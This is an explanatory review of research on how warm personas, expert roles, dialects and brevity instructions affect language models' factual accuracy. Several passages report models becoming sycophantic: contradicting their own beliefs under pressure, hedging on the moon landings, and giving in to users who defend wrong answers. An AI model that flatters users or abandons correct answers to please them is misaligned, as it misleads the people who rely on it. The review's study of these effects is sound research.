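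Neutral training lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across the first three tests, and warm training lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mostly from a mismatch between the training data (long conversations) and the tests (single questions), rather than from warmth.

The TriviaQA results fit that conclusion less well. Llama lost 6 points with warm training and 2 with neutral training, while Qwen3 lost 9 and 5. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, losing 5 points with warm training and 14 with neutral training. With 500 questions, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, so these results don't show whether warm training reduces accuracy more than neutral training does.

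Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, with every answer written in the warm style. This time warmth did little harm to factual accuracy. On TriviaQA, which was not a source of the training examples, Llama and DeepSeek scored the same as before and Qwen3 lost 3 points. Emotional messages did not consistently hurt the warm models more than the untrained ones. When the researchers added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to trivia questions, the untrained Llama lost 4 points and the warm one lost 5, while the untrained DeepSeek lost 4 and the warm one lost 1.

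Other results in the paper suggest that warmth does have drawbacks. After the same training, the three warm models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Copies that used warmth only for emotional topics did better than the warm models in every case. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, for empathy, and its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%. This was a single training run without a neutral comparison, so it is weak evidence about warmth.

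### What each control can answer

The cold models in the *Nature* study were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and, apart from GPT-4o, with the same settings. If the mismatch between conversations and quiz questions were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should have made them too. They didn't, so tone must have mattered in that study.

However, the cold control can't show how much of the loss warmth caused, because a cold style may itself improve accuracy. In an invented example, a model gets 80% of answers right before training, 75% after neutral training, 80% after cold training and 73% after warm training. Someone who saw only the cold control would blame warmth for all 7 lost points, although fine-tuning itself caused 5 of them and the cold style offset that loss. Something like this may have happened with Llama 70B, whose accuracy rose by 7.1 points after cold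 tuning.

A neutral control solves that problem, but the one in the reply has its own flaws. It uses ChatGPT's original answers, while GPT-4o wrote the warm ones, so the two sets differ in author as well as tone. Having GPT-4o also rewrite the answers in a neutral tone would have removed the difference in author, much as Truong and colleagues had passages rewritten in plain English.

Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily, with about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, though they made one pass through the data instead of two. Heavier training may cause more general damage, which could hide a smaller effect of tone. DeepSeek-R1 may be especially vulnerable to this damage because it normally reasons at length before answering, and ordinary chat answers contain no such reasoning.

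The tests differ too. The reply used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and the *Nature* study also found little damage in that format. The study's main claim was about free-text answers, and TriviaQA is the only one of the reply's factual tests that comes close to repeating that setup. The reply's sycophancy test left almost no room for an increase, since the models already sided with the user on about 94 to 96% of questions before warmth training.

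Neither study compared warm, cold and neutral training on the same models with free-text answers. The cold results are good evidence that tone can change the error rate, but any fine-tuning on these conversations would probably have caused some of the 7.43-point effect.

### Whether exact matching penalises warm wording

Shi and colleagues scored TriviaQA by exact match, so a warm model could lose marks for correct answers that contain extra friendly words. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) avoided multiple-choice tests because warm training makes models worse at keeping to the required format.

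This matters most for the reply's experiments with system prompts. When GPT-4o-mini received the warm prompt from the *Nature* study, its TriviaQA score fell from 0.732 to 0.620, the model's largest drop on any factual test. Shi and colleagues point out that paraphrasing may explain part of the drop. Regrading the same answers with a person or a model judge would show how much.

Exact matching can't explain the *Nature* result, because a judge read those answers in full and still found an error rate 4.9 points higher on TriviaQA. Exact matching may reject a correct answer for its wording, while the lenient judge may accept an answer that mentions the truth and then casts doubt on it.

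Mathematics scores can depend heavily on how the test is set up. Ibrahim and colleagues let models work through each problem, and the original Llama 8B solved 77.1%. Shi and colleagues told the same model to be direct and concise, and it solved 39%. With their warm prompt it solved 64.6%, but this gain is probably weak evidence of how warmth affects accuracy, because the longer instructions may have encouraged the model to show its working.

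### Tests on newer models

All five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024, and the newest in the reply dates from 2025. They are now several generations old, and none of these studies fine-tuned a model released in 2026. The results also show no clear trend that could be extended to stronger models. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, lost less accuracy than most on plain questions, but Llama 8B, the least accurate, lost almost none.

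Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, using system prompts instead of training. One prompt told the model to be supportive and validating, to look for reasons the user might be right, and to disagree only very gently. With this prompt, the model scored 53.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. Without it, the model scored 54.3%.

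The supportive prompt reduced accuracy much more when users argued. In a version of TruthfulQA where a simulated user repeatedly defended a wrong answer, it lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 44.7%. A prompt to judge claims on their merits raised accuracy to 81.9%, though people in the same study trusted that version of the model less than the ordinary one.

The supportive prompt combined instructions to be warm and to agree, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two. A model told to find merit in the user's view is partly following instructions when it gives in. The experiment shows that a newer model can still lose accuracy in a supportive role, but it doesn't show that a friendly tone alone would have the same effect.

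### Why warmth and accuracy might conflict

People often soften bad news or tell white lies to protect a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern from human conversations, so training them to sound caring also makes them less likely to contradict people. When asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, one warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions", while the original model said yes. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) offers limited support for this explanation. More agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 small models, but adopting a persona often made a model less sycophantic than it had been without one.

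This explanation fits the errors made with sad or mistaken users better than the errors on trivia, because a user who asks which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in has no feelings to protect or belief to contradict.

Training on human preferences is another possible source. If the people who compare answers tend to choose kind ones over correct ones, models will learn to favor kind answers too, and warm fine-tuning could strengthen that tendency. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose this explanation but did not test it.

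Marks and colleagues' account of personas suggests a third explanation, which would also cover trivia. They argue that training a model to use archaic bird names made it more like a speaker from the nineteenth century. Similarly, training a model to talk like a close friend might make it more like a friend who answers from memory than an expert who checks. If so, the casual style could be causing some of the loss of accuracy.

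The reply's prompt experiments provide weak evidence for this. One prompt made emotional connection the highest priority but did not ask for a casual style. Llama 8B's answers to counselling questions scored 4.69 out of 5 for empathy with this prompt and 4.67 with the close-friend prompt. But its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 7 points with the emotional prompt and 16 with the close-friend prompt, and its accuracy on MedQA fell by 3 and 12. GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score fell by 1 point with the emotional prompt and 11 with the close-friend prompt. The close-friend prompt was also longer and more detailed, so informality is only one possible reason for the difference.

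## Whether assigned roles and dialects change the factual error rate

Users and developers often assign a language model a role with a line such as "You are an expert in history," in the hope of better answers. A model can also reply in slang or in a dialect. Researchers have often measured how roles affect accuracy, but have rarely measured the accuracy of answers written in dialect.

### How a role could bring errors with it

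Models learn from writers who differ in reliability. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give the example of COVID vaccines. The US Centers for Disease Control writes that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe, while the conspiracy website InfoWars writes that contaminants in them can trigger cancer. A model that imitates InfoWars well will repeat its false claims.

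An assigned role could change a model's factual error rate even when the role doesn't mention any beliefs. If formal writers in the training text are right more often than slangy ones, a model could learn to continue formal text with true statements and slangy text with a mixture of true and false ones. Joshi and colleagues propose that reliable writers share a "truthful persona", which a model can recognise from common features of their text, such as formality. In their account, a model that recognises this persona in the context answers as a reliable writer would.

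Joshi and colleagues looked for a truthful persona in Alpaca, an early chat model, using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity as it processed each question, before it began to answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, better than guessing. But the probe may have detected how misleading a question was rather than what kind of writer the model was imitating. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it picked up style or false assumptions in the questions.

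They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the questions and tested it on the other 164. According to a model judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they trained it on false answers instead, the share fell to 10%. Human graders rated 32% of answers truthful before training, 58% after training on true answers and 7% after training on false ones. Since the training and test questions concerned unrelated facts, the model seems to have learned a general tendency to be truthful or untruthful.

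Part of the improvement could simply come from the model learning to say "no", which is often the right answer because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a different set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the human-graded score only from 54% to 59%, which could be chance. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

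### A model that learned who was reliable

To test where such a persona might come from, Joshi and colleagues trained very small models on invented arithmetic. Each equation began with a label for its speaker. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, the same symbol between 3 and 2 might give 5 if the speaker used it to add and 1 if the speaker used it to subtract. In one version of the training text, some speakers used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. In another version, each speaker was reliable about some operators and unreliable about others.

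The models then had to predict how speakers would use an operator that those speakers had never used in training. In the first version, the models predicted that speakers who had been right about the other operators would be right about the new one, and that speakers who had been wrong would be wrong again. In the second version, their predictions showed no clear pattern. A model can therefore learn that a speaker's reliability carries over between topics if it does so in the training text.

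Probes also recovered the true answer from the model's internal activity at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of speaker the model was imitating. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation less than half the time. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that suited the speaker. If large models do the same, a role could make a model give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly.

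None of these experiments varied style. The fine-tuning varied whether the answers were true, and the arithmetic speakers were distinguished by labels rather than by how they talked. The results make it plausible that a casual voice could lower accuracy, but that depends on how strongly casual writing is correlated with error in real training text, which Joshi and colleagues did not measure.

Context can also reduce accuracy much more on one topic than on others. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, after a conversation about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. Compared with no conversation, accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general factual questions and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras. A conversation is not the same as an assigned role, but a role may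 have a similarly uneven effect. If so, a general knowledge test would miss most of the errors it causes.

### Expert roles

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This is the opposite of what we would expect if roles brought a writer's reliability with them. They tested six open models with 12 roles, each in a short, medium and long version. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest role prompts and 66.3% with the longest.

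The same roles raised scores in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a model judge scores out of 10. The long role prompts added 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and technology. They lowered scores by 0.65 points for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. These figures are imprecise because MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category.

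Higher scores on open-ended tasks don't necessarily mean more accurate answers. Hu and colleagues write that the science role added no factual knowledge but led the model to structure its answers in a way the judge preferred. In one writing task, an email asking a supervisor for feedback scored 7 without a role and 9 with one, which added a subject line and a numbered list. By contrast, one model without a role correctly calculated the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. When assigned the role of a mathematics expert, it began by counting nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

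Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes a model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. In line with this idea, longer role prompts reduced accuracy more, and the models trained most heavily to follow system prompts lost the most accuracy. But they did not test the mechanism directly, and a long prompt might distract a model even without assigning a role. Some of their other results also suggest that the added text itself may have an effect. Models trained on worked examples from a stronger reasoning model got better MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science with any role, relevant or not.

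Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reached a more favourable conclusion about expert roles. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks with known answers, covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Roles that another model tailored to each question, such as "an expert in Minoan civilization", produced small but significant gains on average, while general ones such as "an expert in history" did not.

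The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-sentence roles matched to the task, and Hu and colleagues found that short prompts did the least harm. Hu and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, who tested 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. These results suggest that an expert role is unlikely to improve factual accuracy much and may reduce it, especially if the description is long.

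### Names, colours and levels of education

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green." In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Names or colours significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

These figures describe the worst of twelve names or six colours on each task, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical one. Suppose each name changes 10% of a model's answers on a 200-question task and is as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one. The names would have no effect on accuracy on average, but the worst of the twelve would still lower it by about 3 points by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain a loss of 30 points, though, and it can't explain the whole effect, because a separate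 analysis that averaged over the names and colours also found a significant drop.

Some of that loss may not come from factual mistakes, because the program that graded the responses used fixed patterns and could have missed correct answers with unusual wording.

The effect of education is closer to what the idea of imported errors predicts. The models played people at six levels, from "uneducated" to "graduate level". Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points with each level, or about 3.5 points over the whole range, although the graduate persona did not fit the pattern. A real person with no schooling would fall much further behind, so the models mostly kept their own knowledge when they played one. Accuracy followed the order of education on more than half of the tasks for the largest Llama and Gemma models, but usually didn't for the smaller models or for Qwen models of any size.

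### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A lower score doesn't show whether a role made a model give up a correct answer or the model was guessing all along. To separate the two, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first tested what each model knew. They asked three small open models each question six times and kept the questions that a model got right every time. Then they asked those questions again, preceded by different text.

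Some of the new prompts included an instruction to be accurate, some were worded like ordinary requests, and ten used a persona. Averaged across the three models, the persona prompts led to wrong answers on 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 11.4% of those from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The rates were 4.7% and 9.9% for the prompts with accuracy instructions, and 4.6% and 8.9% for the ordinary requests.

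The persona therefore added few errors beyond those that came with any change of prompt. Even an instruction to be truthful made Llama 3.1 8B change its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Different kinds of prompts also made the same model fail on largely different questions. These errors look more like general instability than like a model adopting the beliefs of a less reliable speaker.

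The result may not apply to assigned roles. Simhi and colleagues' example of a persona is a nervous person asking for help ("I was kinda wondering if, uh, maybe you could help me"), which is a voice for the user rather than for the model. The models also wrote at most five tokens per answer, so they had no room to add doubtful details in character.

### Eight models with and without a role

Most of these tests required a short answer or a choice between options, but people who assign roles usually want something longer. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as a cardiologist asked to write a clinical guideline. They copied each request without the role and added the same checkable rules to both versions, such as a set number of sentences or a ban on commas. A simulated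 user then continued each conversation for three to five turns.

A program checked the rules, and the largest Qwen model graded the answers with a checklist for each task. "Domain correctness" covered the accuracy of claims, calculations and procedures. "Non-fabrication" covered unsupported specific details, such as statistics, studies and quotations. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed when the model had a role.

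| Model | Instruction following | Domain correctness | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | −24.53 | +6.13 | −2.45 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −26.95 | +6.63 | −1.60 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −27.06 | +8.04 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −28.93 | +9.07 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.06 | +4.53 | +0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −16.97 | −4.61 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.29 | +1.58 | −1.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.14 | +0.46 | −0.84 |

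A program checked whether the model followed instructions, so the large fall doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. An answer with nine sentences instead of the required eight can still be entirely correct, so the fall isn't a measure of truth. But it could make a model with a role look less accurate in studies that require a fixed answer format.

The evidence about facts is much weaker. Ji and colleagues write in their abstract that a role "increases unsupported real-world specificity through persona-induced elaboration", but their table shows an average fall in non-fabrication of only 0.9 points, and two of the eight models improved slightly. The fall also disappeared when they adjusted for answer length. That adjustment matters less to users, who read the whole answer, including every unsupported detail.

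Nobody looked up the details in the answers, so an answer could lose marks for a correct statistic without a source. Ji and colleagues warn against treating the score as a count of verified falsehoods. They classified 321 failures that the largest Qwen model made in its assigned roles. About a third were unsupported statistics and a quarter were names of people, organisations or other entities, but it is unknown how many of these were false.

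Domain correctness rose in seven models, which seems to contradict the losses on MMLU. The judge may have given higher scores to prose that sounded expert. When Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models grade 200 of the pairs again, domain correctness rose or fell depending on the judge. The increases were also concentrated in the original judge's own family, averaging 7.5 points for the four Qwen models and 0.5 for the other four.

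One published pair of answers shows why it is hard to judge whether an assigned role changes the error rate. A model was asked for a method of predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, it described a generic prediction program. As a data scientist, it named specific techniques and warned that giving large amounts of fluid could harm patients with brain injuries. The score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. More specific advice may be better, but a grader would need to check the medicine to know whether it was correct.

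Three people also graded 100 pairs and agreed with the judge about as much as they agreed with one another. So the judge applied the checklists much as people would, but both the judge and the people could still have missed plausible mistakes.

### Answers written in a dialect

In 2026, two groups trained models to write in different varieties of English. Neither counted factual errors in the resulting dialect answers.

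Kou and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to match the amount of dialect in a user's message. It solved 60.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 60.5% for a control model. However, GSM8K's questions are in standard English, and the training had taught the model to answer those in standard English too. The scores show that the training did not damage the model's mathematics, but they do not measure its accuracy when it writes in dialect.

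In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on text from 18 varieties of English and then rewarded features of Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They checked the models' knowledge with GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Qwen3 8B scored 36.6% before training and between 36.4% and 39.9% afterwards, depending on the final training method. Gemma 3 4B rose from 27.8% to between 29.8% and 33.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 31.4% to between 28.8% and 30.3%. Guessing would give 25%. The test has a few hundred questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

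The training method sometimes mattered more than the dialect. Two methods both encouraged dialect, but on a set of reasoning tasks, Llama's score fell from 46.5% to 30.7% with one and rose to 48.0% with the other. Painter and colleagues assessed the dialect separately, using 25 casual prompts about subjects such as food and opinions. Raters compared how dialectal the answers were and did not judge whether they were true.

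The closest thing to a direct test is *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics in English, Nigerian Pidgin and three other languages. Pidgin is a creole that developed partly from English, so it is further from standard English than most dialects are. In an extra test, the models read the Pidgin questions but answered in English.

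| Question | Answer | Correct, average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 20.1% |
| Pidgin | Pidgin | 17.5% |
| Pidgin | English | 18.0% |

Switching the answers from Pidgin to English gained only half a point, which could easily be chance. Most of the small gap between the first two rows therefore seems to come from the language of the question rather than that of the answer.

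This is weak evidence that writing in Pidgin is harmless. The models gave only the answer, without explanation, and many answers were numbers, which look the same in both languages. The models also got few of these statistics right to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall much. On matching questions about Britain and the United States, where accuracy in English was about 50%, asking and answering in Pidgin lowered it by roughly 5 points. Afolabi and colleagues did not report the extra test for those questions. They also did not test English questions with Pidgin answers, which is what happens when a user asks a chatbot in standard English to reply in Pidgin.

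There is equally little evidence about casual answers. The close-friend prompt described earlier lowered accuracy, but it specified warmth as well as informality. Nobody appears to have changed only the register of a model's answers, from formal to casual, and counted the errors.

A developer might try to avoid this problem by having the model write a standard answer first and then restyle it. That could keep the persona's style from affecting the facts in the first answer, but restyling can introduce new errors. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) describes a small OpenAI model that turned "good god how old are you" into a remark about "the age of the individual in question", changing a question to one person into a comment about another. The model also got some numbers wrong. Errors may be less common when a model makes formal text casual, because it doesn't have to guess the subject or context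 that casual sentences often leave out.

### Why questions in dialect are a different test

Researchers have more often put the user's question in dialect. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 2,850 MMLU questions in African American English. Across seven models, accuracy fell by an average of about 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities and 7 in science and technology. GPT-4 fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science.

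*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* found much smaller losses when software rewrote the questions using fixed grammar rules. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% in standard English and 69.2% in African American English. The rewriting method may explain some of the difference between the studies. When Zhou, Wan and colleagues converted their questions back to standard English, 93.7% kept the same meaning, so rewriting may have made a few harder or impossible to answer correctly.

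The reductions of up to 20% reported in the second paper's abstract were measured only on questions that a model had already answered correctly in standard English. On that subset of MMLU, Singaporean English lowered Gemma 2B's accuracy by 21.6 points. Over all the rewritten questions, its accuracy was 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English. Gemma was often guessing, so rewording the questions turned some lucky guesses into wrong answers and some unlucky ones into right answers. Counting only the questions it first answered correctly therefore overstates the harm.

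Particular features of a question can matter more than its general style. Three grammar rules, including the one that turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying", each accounted for at least 45% of the lost accuracy on the questions where they applied. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), requests in four dialects lowered accuracy on questions about emails by 2.6 to 3.9 points, while casual wording made no significant difference. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that casual spoken phrasing significantly lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations of model and test. Much of that loss came from fillers such as "um", and adding them to clean questions reproduced almost the whole drop for one Llama model.

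None of this shows what happens when the chatbot itself uses dialect. A model may misunderstand a question that contains an unfamiliar construction. If the user writes in standard English and asks for a reply in dialect, the question is familiar, so any extra mistakes must arise while the model composes the answer. These could be imported errors, or details it adds to sound authentic. Testing a model on dialect questions can't reveal such mistakes if it answers in standard English.

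The models' answers are usually in the standard dialect. In the first of these studies, the models explained their answers in standard English, and in the second, the software changed only the questions. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026) put 4,000 questions to 19 models and told them to answer in standard Bengali to make the comparison fairer. That is a sensible way to study comprehension, but it removes the effect of the answer's dialect.

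The two effects may still overlap, because a question's dialect can change the register of the reply. Zhou, Wan and colleagues found that all seven models wrote simpler explanations for questions in African American English, by 5 to 11 points on a 100-point readability scale. The models may have lost accuracy partly because they reasoned more simply, or they may have misunderstood the questions and simplified their explanations for an unrelated reason.

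### Instructions to be brief

Many personas, such as a curt assistant or an efficient professional, speak concisely. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, found that most models gave more false information when told to be concise. One likely reason is that correcting a misconception takes more words than accepting it. For example, a model asked to explain in one sentence why a famous battle was lost may give a reason even if the battle was won.

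Model judges can rate longer answers more highly, so the researchers manually checked 50 verdicts on concise answers and 50 on ordinary ones, and found three mistakes in each group. A large bias against short answers is therefore unlikely, although a difference of several percentage points could go undetected in a sample this small.

The same instruction also affects models differently. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a request for brief answers shortened large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' answers by only 15%. If two models are told to be terse, a difference in their accuracy may therefore depend partly on how much each one shortened its answers.
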